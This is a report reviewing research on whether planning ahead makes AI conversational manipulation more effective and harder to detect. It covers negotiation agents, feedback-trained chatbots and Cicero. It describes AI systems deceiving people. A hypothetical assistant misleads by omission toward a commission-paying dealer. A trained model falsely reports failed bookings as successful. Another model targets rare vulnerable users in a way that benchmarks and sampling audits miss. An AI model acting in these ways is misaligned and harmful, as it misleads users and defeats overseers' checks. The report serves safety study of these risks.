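# Does long-horizon planning make conversational manipulation more effective and harder to spot?

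## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Conversational manipulation means influencing the other party in a dialogue by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Long-horizon planning in a dialogue means choosing each message with possible later messages in mind. AI systems now hold long conversations with very many people, and a system that plans well could in principle pursue a manipulative aim through a series of messages that each look harmless.

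Suppose Maria asks a chat assistant where to keep her savings. The assistant asks how much she has and what the money is for, and she says she has 30,000 euros and wants to buy a flat. It asks what would upset her most, and she says losing the money. It then tells her, truthfully, that banks sometimes fail and that the state guarantees deposits only up to a limit. When Maria asks what careful people do, it replies that some of them keep part of their savings in gold, and it names a well-reviewed dealer. No message contains a falsehood or a threat, and someone who saw only one of them would have little reason to object. But the guarantee covers 100,000 euros, more than three times what Maria has, and the dealer pays a commission to the firm that runs the assistant.

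Maria is the target, the person (or, in some experiments, the AI system) that an agent is trying to influence. Each message by either party is a turn. The omission in the example is visible only to someone who compares the turn about the guarantee with Maria's first answer. Even the whole transcript doesn't show how the assistant arrived at its sequence of turns. It may have worked out early on where its questions would lead, or it may have reproduced a salesman's script one reply at a time. The second is possible because language models learn from human text that contains plenty of manipulation, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

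### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on beliefs or actions that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The term excludes coercion, which relies on something like a threat of violence. It includes rational persuasion and manipulation, both of which involve output likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision.

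Other writers use "persuasion" only for rational influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which skips that process. This report uses the narrower sense because it is more useful for a question about manipulation. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through reasons or information that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often by hiding the aim.

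Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. Philosophers usually add that the deceiver must do it on purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that "deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that doesn't produce the false belief isn't deception. A speaker can deceive without saying anything false by paltering, which means saying something true to imply something false. The encyclopedia's example is Bill Clinton's statement that there "is" no improper relationship, which invited listeners to conclude that there never had been one. A speaker can also deceive by staying silent. Maria's assistant does both when it makes true remarks about failing banks but doesn't mention how high the limit is.

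El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a kind of manipulation. An agent can also manipulate someone without deceiving them, because it can play on their guilt or fear without giving them a false belief.

### Where the borders are disputed

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that it does. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation is sometimes overt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative and which are hard to miss. Nagging is also a counterexample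 to the weaker view that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the intention. Lawmakers avoided the dispute in Recital 29 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers both techniques that people are not aware of and techniques that they notice but cannot resist.

If manipulation were hidden from its target by definition, no target could notice it, and it would make no sense to ask whether planning makes it harder to notice. The weaker wording, that manipulators *often* hide their aim, leaves that question to the evidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, hedges in the same way.

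Intent raises a similar difficulty. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that notions of AI manipulation differ along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This makes no claim about consciousness, but it does make planning part of the concept. If manipulation required this kind of intent, a system that does not plan could not manipulate, and there would be nothing to compare the planner with. The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns the likely effect of the output, however the output was produced. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European ban on manipulative techniques also applies where nobody intended to manipulate.

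Real conversations mix the categories even when the definitions are settled. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. Selective use of true information is also hard to classify. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate has told the truth, but ethicists still argue over whether choosing the more encouraging version manipulates the patient.

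### Two claims, not one

The worry about planning contains two claims. The first, about effect, is that planning increases the assistant's influence on its target. For example, Maria would be more likely to buy gold after talking to an assistant that plans ahead than after talking to an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The second, about detection, is that planning lowers the chance that anyone notices the manipulation, whether Maria or a monitor (a person or program that checks conversations for manipulation).

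Planning could make manipulation more effective without making it harder to spot, or the reverse. An agent might plan a hard sell that works very well but that everybody recognises as one. Another might try to escape notice by choosing messages so mild that they barely influence anyone. It isn't obvious in advance how the two properties should interact. Staying inconspicuous means giving up pressure and blunt appeals that might have worked, but a target who spots the aim can resist, so concealment may also increase influence.

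Some tests combine effectiveness and concealment in one score. In OpenAI's game "Make Me Say", which El-Sayed and colleagues mention, one AI system has to get its conversation partner to say a particular codeword without arousing suspicion. A model that wins more often than its predecessor may have become better at steering the conversation or at hiding that it is doing so, and the win rate alone does not show which.

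*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between a model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, or how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline. Propensity is a proxy for harm in the process, the disrespect to someone's reasoning that occurs whether or not the tactic works, while efficacy is a proxy for harm in the outcome, which requires that the tactic succeed and that the change go against the person's interests. The paper calls the second measure *persuasive* efficacy because it includes every change of mind, even those produced by good arguments. Any experiment that records only how far opinions moved has the same limitation.

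### Four things that pass for planning

People who worry about planning may have any of four things in mind, and an AI system can have one without the rest.

The simplest of these is having more turns. An agent has more chances to learn about the target, answer objections and repeat itself in twenty turns than in a single message. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the exchange lets a system adjust its approach as replies come in, and that prolonged contact allows influence in steps too small to notice. Neither requires a plan, since an agent can simply react to each reply as it arrives.

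Private reasoning, which researchers also call chain of thought, is text that a model writes before its reply and does not show to the other party. A model may use it to plan the next ten turns, but it may also use it to check a fact, guess the target's mood or improve the wording of its reply.

Planning in the strict sense is lookahead, in which the agent simulates how the conversation might continue after each of several candidate messages and sends the one that leads to the best simulated result. The number of future turns it considers is its planning horizon. An experimenter can shorten the horizon and see what changes.

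Training on long-run outcomes shapes a model before the conversation begins. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for the result of a whole conversation, such as a sale, instead of grading single replies. The trained model may then open with well-placed questions out of something like habit, without simulating how the conversation will go.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies three effects of longer training horizons, not all of which encourage influence. First, a longer horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence, since it cannot learn a ten-step strategy if training only credits it for five steps. Second, it can make influence worthwhile. In the paper's toy example, a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first conspiracy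 recommendation at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. The total is 0 over two steps and +100 over three, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has reason to convert him only if it counts at least three steps.

The third effect, by contrast, is that lengthening the horizon will sometimes remove manipulation, because the system can then take its delayed downsides into account. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimises one step ahead will always choose clickbait, so manipulation does not require a long horizon, but a system with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it.

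Short-horizon training also does not guarantee that multi-step strategies never appear. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training systems to optimise only for the short term, notes that such a system could still hit on one by luck, if the moves that look best now also happen to pay off later. The paper describes it as highly unlikely that a system would find and exploit harmful long-term strategies this way without explicit planning. This is a reason to distinguish the training horizon from any planning the system does once people are talking to it.

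A result for one of the four does not carry over to the others, because each involves something besides foresight. Longer conversations may change more minds simply because they contain more information. Private reasoning could help by producing better single messages. A model rewarded for sales may have learned to make its offer more often. Lookahead also adds computation and a simulation of the target, which might help even an agent that considers only the next reply. A clean experiment would hold the model, the number of turns and the available information constant and vary only the planning horizon.

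### Two ways to spread influence over time

An agent with many turns can use them in different ways, one of which is to make many small pushes. Over a month of chats about recipes and train times, Maria's assistant might occasionally remark that banks are fragile or that cautious people own some gold. Stealth persuasion means arguing for a position in passing like this, whenever a conversation offers an opening, without ever revealing the aim. Each push gives slight evidence of the aim, and that evidence accumulates for anyone who keeps a record.

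The agent can instead send harmless messages first and make a single request later. Maria's assistant spends the month helping with her tax return, competently and honestly, and then recommends the dealer once. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists a human example of this tactic, doing someone a small favour before asking for what you want so that they feel obliged. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that trust and rapport serve honest argument as well as manipulation. A manipulator's month of tax help can therefore match, word for word, that of an assistant with no further aim, so the only evidence is in the request or its connection to the earlier messages.

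The two patterns also differ in how much planning they require. Small pushes require little more than a fixed aim and the ability to notice opportunities. Favours that serve the assistant's aim only at the end look more planned, but an assistant trained to be friendly will build trust anyway, and the request may arise later for unrelated reasons.

### Measuring effect and detection

Researchers often report effects on people in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If those who talked to a chatbot average 54 and a comparison group who did not averages 50, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that effect would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. This unit lets readers compare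 a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale.

A detector's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. If 50 conversations are manipulative and it flags 40 of them, its recall is 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations, the rate is 2%. Judging a detector requires both numbers, because one that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%.

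Both numbers depend on what counts as a case. Someone who scores whole conversations counts Maria's as one harmful case, while someone who scores each message separately has to decide which of the assistant's messages, if any, was harmful.

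## How a dialogue agent plans ahead, and what this did in negotiation

Much of the research on planning in dialogue concerns negotiation, because the final deal can be scored for each party. An agent can use these scores to look ahead during a conversation, and developers can use them beforehand to train the agent with multi-turn reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a message by simulation

Before each message, a lookahead agent works through these steps:

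1. It writes several candidate messages.
2. For each candidate it simulates several continuations of the conversation, inventing the other party's replies as well as its own later messages.
3. It scores the outcome of every simulated conversation, for example by the value of the goods it would receive.
4. It averages the scores for each candidate.
5. It sends the candidate with the highest average.

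When the other party answers, the agent starts again from the new situation, so its plan can change at every turn.

In symbols, let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a candidate message, *o* the outcome of the conversation and *r(o)* the agent's score for that outcome. The expected outcome of sending *m* is

V(h, m) = E[ r(o) | h, m ]

where E stands for the average over all possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. No agent can go through every continuation, so it runs *n* simulations and uses their average score, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n, as an estimate.

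Suppose the other party offers the agent a deal worth 6 points. The agent can accept or hold out for 9. In five simulations of holding out, the other party gives in four times and walks away once, so the scores are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 0. The average is 7.2, which is more than 6, so the agent holds out. If the other party had walked away in two of the simulations, the average would have been 5.4 and the agent would have accepted.

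These simulations run to the end of the conversation. An agent with a shorter planning horizon would stop after a turn or two and estimate how well the conversation was going. The agent sends whichever candidate message has the best simulated outcomes, even if it is misleading, unless the score includes a penalty for misleading people.

Developers can also run the simulations before anyone talks to the agent. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) uses simulated conversations to generate training examples for social dialogue.

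### Training on the result of a whole conversation

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. In the multi-turn version, the model usually trains with a simulated partner. The training algorithm spreads credit for the final result over the model's messages, so a question that achieved nothing at the time can become more likely because the conversation ended well.

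The credit early messages get for later rewards depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9 per turn, a reward one turn later counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two turns later counts for 81%.

Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 if a customer agrees to buy something and 0 otherwise. If it asks now, it succeeds with probability 0.2. If it spends five turns building rapport first, the probability rises to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, waiting is worth 0.9⁵ × 0.5 = 0.295, more than the 0.2 from asking now. With a factor of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8⁵ × 0.5 = 0.164, which is less. The break-even factor is about 0.83. A small change to this one training setting can therefore determine whether building rapport first gives a higher expected reward, and the calculation is the same whether or not the rapport is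 manipulative.

A high discount factor makes such a strategy worthwhile but does not guarantee that a model will learn it. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so it must build rapport and then make the request in some practice conversations. Long conversations also make it harder to work out which messages led to the reward.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built agents with both methods. They first collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair had to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but the two valued them differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

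The researchers trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues. Because it learned to predict both sides' messages, it could also play the other party in simulations. They then tried to improve on this imitation agent. One version practised against a fixed copy of the imitation agent and learned from the points it won. Another used lookahead, writing ten candidate messages at each turn and simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each. A third version combined both methods.

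The table gives average points out of 10, with the agent's score first and its partner's second. Failed negotiations count as 0.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Lookahead | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% |
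| Both | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lookahead added 1.9 points against the imitation agent but only 0.5 against people. The combined agent bargained harder, and people walked away more often, with 43% of its negotiations with them ending without a deal. When it did reach a deal, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent. Because so many negotiations failed, its overall average against people was slightly lower than the imitation agent's, though still higher than its human partners'.

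The experiment tests lookahead but does not isolate the effect of the planning horizon. The imitation agent was given the values of its items but did not optimise its score, whereas the lookahead agent both optimised its score and took later turns into account. No agent optimised its score while looking only one turn ahead, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from foresight.

The reinforcement learning also had a shorter horizon than its discount factor of 0.95 suggests, because the formula applies the discount to each word instead of each turn. The human dialogues averaged about 50 words. In a dialogue of that length, the opening words would receive about 8% of the credit given to the last ones (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

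The paper's best-known observation is that the agent asked for items that were worthless to it, then appeared to make a concession by giving them up. In one dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to the combined agent, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats and offered the rest. The person agreed, and the agent got all 10 of its points while the person got 6.

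Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of this feigned interest, though they give no count, and conclude that their agents learned to deceive without being designed to. They also explain how choosing messages to reach a goal can encourage deception. People in the training data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitates them will seldom bluff. But an agent that uses lookahead can choose an unlikely message, such as a bluff, if it appears among the candidates and leads to good simulated outcomes.

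The dialogue about the hats is weaker evidence that the tactic worked. Nobody asked the person whether they believed the agent wanted the books, and they might have accepted the final split at the start. Someone reading only the transcript would see ordinary haggling, because only the agent's private list of values shows that the books were worthless to it. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether anyone could detect the bluff.

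### Where lookahead goes wrong

A lookahead agent chooses well only if its simulated partner behaves like the real one. The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked better against the imitation agent than against people, many of whom preferred getting nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulations did not capture that preference well. The combined agent also tended to open a message with "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated real partners. In the human data such openings usually came just before the end of a negotiation, so the simulated partner may have been likely to accept whatever followed.

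An accurate picture of the other party may not be enough either. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) report a finding from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) that language models formed accurate pictures of their opponents in negotiation but failed to use them to win concessions. In one of that paper's experiments, agents had to complete a short trade plan before every message. They named something they could easily give up and something to demand in return, then combined the two into a conditional offer. This plan covers a single exchange and involves no simulation of what might follow.

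Lookahead also takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates and five simulations of each, the agent simulates 50 conversations for every message it sends. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the computation used by a modern planner in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*. Their system chooses among types of message, such as different bargaining moves, and leaves the wording to a language model. It simulates conversations, increases the probability of the moves that led to the best result, and repeats the process. A deeper version runs this whole search many times and learns from the best results.

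The planner was tested on dialogues in which one party tries to persuade another to donate to charity. A language model judged whether the planner's reply or ChatGPT's was more persuasive. The planner won 68.6% of these comparisons with the shallower search, which ran in 239 seconds, and 77.5% with the deeper one, which ran in 1,039 seconds. GDP-Zero, an earlier planner based on tree search, won 58.7% and ran in 636 seconds. The win rates reflect the language model's judgments, and the test involved no actual donations.

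In simulated price negotiations, deeper search did not reliably get the buyer a better price. Wang and colleagues tested four language models, and deeper search slightly raised the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' target prices with two of them and lowered it with the other two. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 0.64 to 0.52. One possible reason is that the planner's reward favoured reaching a deal quickly. Deeper search with ChatGPT also shortened the average negotiation from 3.1 turns to 2.6.

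Wang and colleagues limited simulated conversations to ten turns at both search depths, so search depth here does not measure planning horizon. The deeper search does more computation within that limit. Their results therefore show the effect of extra planning effort, but not whether looking further ahead would help.

The remaining weakness is drift from natural language. When Lewis and colleagues trained two agents against each other and updated both, the agents' messages diverged from human language. The researchers reduced this divergence, but did not eliminate it, by keeping one agent fixed and regularly retraining the other on human dialogues. They then had each agent rank 2,083 messages written by people and checked the rank of the message a person had actually sent. Its average rank was 522 for the imitation agent and 844 for the lookahead agent, with lower numbers meaning more human-like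 choices. They note that the difference may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

Few people in the experiment seemed to realise they were talking to a machine, though odd language could in principle expose a planning agent. Newer designs, such as Wang and colleagues' and the Diplomacy agent Cicero, make the language less odd by separating the plan from the wording.

### Rewarding a model for approval

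Training a chatbot on user ratings rewards approval, which people can give for bad reasons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, talk to simulated users who gave positive or negative feedback. After each round they trained the model on this feedback, and they repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

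In the conversations, users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action, or answers to political questions. The researchers designed users who would sometimes reward bad behaviour. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see, and users tended to give negative feedback if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and it sometimes questioned whether the user should make the trip. In the advice conversations, it learned to leave out the negative consequences of the risky action.

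Williams and colleagues then made only some of the emotional-support users vulnerable. Another language model wrote background stories implying that a user either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Only the vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while responding appropriately to everyone else. It did so even in a version where the stories did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

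Targeting of this kind makes manipulation hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often failed to detect it too, because training left the model's scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

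To try to prevent the behaviour, the researchers added examples from ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini recognised open encouragement of harm fairly well but often missed subtler steering.

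None of this required a long planning horizon, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory experiments the researchers trained over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, though they did not test that prediction. The results show that a model can learn hard-to-detect manipulation without learning to plan over many turns.

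The users' weaknesses were built into the simulation, so the study cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. It does show that a chatbot can learn through training to find such people if they exist, even when they are rare.

### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Williams and colleagues looked for particular kinds of bad behaviour. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead measured how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. They call this belief misalignment:

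belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy neighbourhood. Suppose the buyer starts out undecided about all five features, giving each a probability of 0.5. The distance from the truth is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the seller convinces the buyer that the house is big and the neighbourhood quiet, the distance rises to 1 + 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 3.5. Over four messages, the score is (3.5 − 2.5) ÷ 4 = 0.25, before the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

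The measure is based on beliefs, so it can detect misleading true remarks as well as lies. But it can miss false beliefs because true ones offset them. If the same seller truthfully mentions the garage and the basement, the distance falls back to 2.5 and the score is 0, although the buyer still holds two false beliefs. Failing to correct a false belief the buyer already holds also adds nothing to the score.

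In the experiments, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs. To check the measure of belief misalignment, 20 people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with that measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.67 with a simpler one, the share of messages that a judge model classified as deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models on the house task, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and the bargaining game from *Deal or No Deal?*. The models were deceptive in about 26% of turns without being instructed to deceive. The judge model flagged more messages in bargaining (40%) than in the charity appeal (17%), but belief misalignment was higher in the charity appeal (0.51) than in bargaining (0.36). The charity workers left their listeners with the least accurate picture, even though their individual messages looked fairly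 honest to the judge.

The researchers then used multi-turn reinforcement learning to reduce deception in the house task, training Llama-3.1-8B with a penalty for belief misalignment over the conversation. The most successful version scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model, a reduction of 77.6%. Its task reward was lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. Training on filtered example dialogues gave a smaller reduction, to 0.25, but kept the task reward at 0.52.

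The researchers measured this reduction with the same measure they had trained the model to improve, so part of it may reflect the model learning to satisfy the measure rather than becoming more honest. The method also needs a list of facts to check against, which the researchers had because they had invented the house. Developers rarely have such a list for ordinary conversations.

Another version received a reward only for task success. Its belief misalignment was 0.44, close to the untrained model's 0.42. But the training failed to make it better at the task, and its task reward was 0.40, below the untrained model's 0.52. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether rewarding success increases deception, because a seller that became more successful might learn to behave differently.

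### Rewarding a model for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues did train stronger negotiators. In their game, a buyer and a seller bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a highest price they will pay, and the seller has a lowest price they will take. The gap between these limits is the surplus they can divide. In every round, both send a message and name a price, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price reaches the seller's. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, and rewarded it only for its own share of the surplus.

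A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit lowered the average price by 45% of the surplus. A trained seller that knew the buyer's limit raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. Both also became less honest. On a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against one's own interest, GPT-5.2's ratings fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. One version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so its partners lost money by trading.

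To find out whether the words mattered, the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices. In one test, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to 1%. The seller kept its price advantage, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. Apparently, the buyer used its messages to get a better price, while the seller made aggressive offers that partners rarely accepted without them.

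This is stronger evidence that rewarding results can produce dishonest negotiators, since nobody rewarded deception and the models became better at the task. But it comes from one small model with its private reasoning switched off, and the researchers did not vary the time horizon used in training.

More deception did not always mean more success, so counting lies is a poor way to measure an agent's influence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without extra training and found that a party who knew both limits tended to mislead the other but got the smaller share. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a buyer facing a better-informed seller captured 70% of the surplus. Uninformed parties opened with extreme demands, and informed parties conceded too much. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar result for bidding agents, which deceived more often when their instructions permitted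 it but did not win more. High-performing models without a reasoning stage won 80% of contests when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it.

### Carrying private reasoning from turn to turn

Some models reason privately before each message, but many chat systems discard that reasoning once the model has replied. In those systems, a model that works out a bargaining strategy in its first turn has to reconstruct it from the visible conversation in its second.

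Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested a way around this. A model usually keeps its reasoning while it waits for a tool, such as a search engine, to return a result. The researchers therefore presented the other party as a tool, so that each message the model sent was a request to the tool and each reply was the result. The models received no additional training.

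Chen and colleagues compared this format with ordinary chat in several tasks, including a charity appeal, in which the other party could donate up to $2, and a price negotiation. In the negotiation, the model played a buyer. Its margin was 0 if it paid the midpoint between the two sides' target prices and 1 if it paid its own target price.

| Measure and model | Chat without reasoning | Chat with reasoning | Tool format |
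|---|---|---|---|
| Donation, Qwen3.8-Flash | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.76 |
| Donation, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | $0.66 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin, Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Buyer's margin, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The tool format helped much more with negotiation than with donations, where DeepSeek's average rose by only two cents. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell slightly but stayed above 90%.

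Most of the improvement must have come from something about the tool format other than keeping earlier reasoning. In a control experiment where Qwen kept its earlier reasoning in an ordinary chat, its margin rose from 0.51 to only 0.57, compared with 0.73 in the tool format, and donations did not rise. Presenting the conversation as tool use may have helped by drawing on the models' extensive training in completing tasks with tools.

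The tool format also reduced average reasoning per decision by 42% to 82% compared with ordinary chat with reasoning, depending on the model and task, so the models did not obviously plan more at each turn. The researchers did not add lookahead or vary the planning horizon.

In the negotiations, models acting as buyers made lower opening offers in the tool format than in ordinary chat, by 3.7% of the listing price. They then raised their offers by more, but still finished lower by 2% of the listing price. In the private reasoning that the researchers examined, the models considered leaving room to bargain in both formats, but they acted on the idea differently.

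In a social task chosen because the gains there were large, Qwen had to invite someone on a weekend trip. After a refusal, it asked about the other person's existing plans in 9 of 15 conversations, compared with 2 of 15 in ordinary chat with reasoning. It never got the person to agree to the original weekend, but it more often arranged a definite next step towards a later trip. This looks like a better reaction to new information, which doesn't require having planned for the refusal.

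A simpler explanation for the extra donations is that, in ordinary chat, the models sometimes suggested giving less than $1 in their opening reply. Every conversation ended as soon as the donor named a valid amount, so a model that suggested starting small had no chance to ask for more. The tool format's gains came from the simulated donors for whom it avoided such suggestions. For donors to whom neither format suggested a small amount early on, average donations were similar or slightly lower with the tool format.

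## Diplomacy: planning, honesty and betrayal over a long game

Most of the negotiations described so far had two parties and ended after a few messages. Diplomacy is a board game that can last for hours or even months, so players have time to win someone's trust and then betray it. Seven players compete for 34 key territories called supply centres, and whoever captures 18 wins. In each round, the players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's. The larger force wins a battle and there are no dice, so players need allies to make much progress. But promises are not binding, so a player who has agreed to support a neighbour's attack can march into the neighbour's undefended home instead.

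### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planner that chooses moves and a language model that then writes messages to fit them. Before each message, Cicero went through these steps:

1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, using a model that imitates human players.
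2. The planner revised these predictions on the assumption that players also pursue their own interests, and chose Cicero's best moves in response.
3. Cicero decided which moves it would like the recipient to make. It considered only moves that would benefit the recipient or that the recipient seemed likely to make anyway, and picked the one that was best for Cicero.
4. The language model wrote several candidate messages to fit both sets of moves, which the researchers call the intent.
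5. Filters rejected messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

The second step protects the agent from being too trusting. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a player who tells the agent they are glad it agreed to leave Paris. In human games, people mostly write this after a real agreement, so an agent that only imitates human players might leave Paris even if that was a terrible move.

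The researchers call their planning algorithm piKL. It assumes that each player *i* wants to maximise

U = u(π, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here π stands for the probabilities with which the player chooses each possible move, π₋ᵢ for the other players' probabilities, and u for the value the player can expect as a result. The imitation model's prediction, which takes the conversation into account, is τ. The term D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. At each step of the calculation, piKL gives a move *a* a weight proportional to

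τ(a) · exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

where Q(a) is the value of the move given the current predictions about everyone else. Since each player's best move depends on what the others do, the algorithm repeats this many times and averages the results.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England will withdraw and a 20% chance that it will attack. Withdrawing is worth 0.3 to England and attacking is worth 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × e³ ≈ 16.1 and 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9, so the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40%. If λ is 0.02, it rises to 97%. Cicero could therefore lower its estimate that a promise will be kept without having a lie detector, because the other player would gain by breaking it.

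piKL treats each round as a separate game. The more distant future enters only through the value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which Cicero learned by playing against itself. The researchers did not simulate conversations in that training because this would have been extremely expensive. Cicero therefore had a long planning horizon on the board but a very short one in conversation. It could estimate what a territory would be worth later in the game, but not what England's trust would be worth.

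Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in relation to the current round's moves and did not model how messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Meta AI's announcement went further, saying that Cicero could work out that it would need a particular player's support later and devise a strategy to win that person's favour. The system described in the paper had no component for planning such a strategy through dialogue, although its moves might have helped a future ally.

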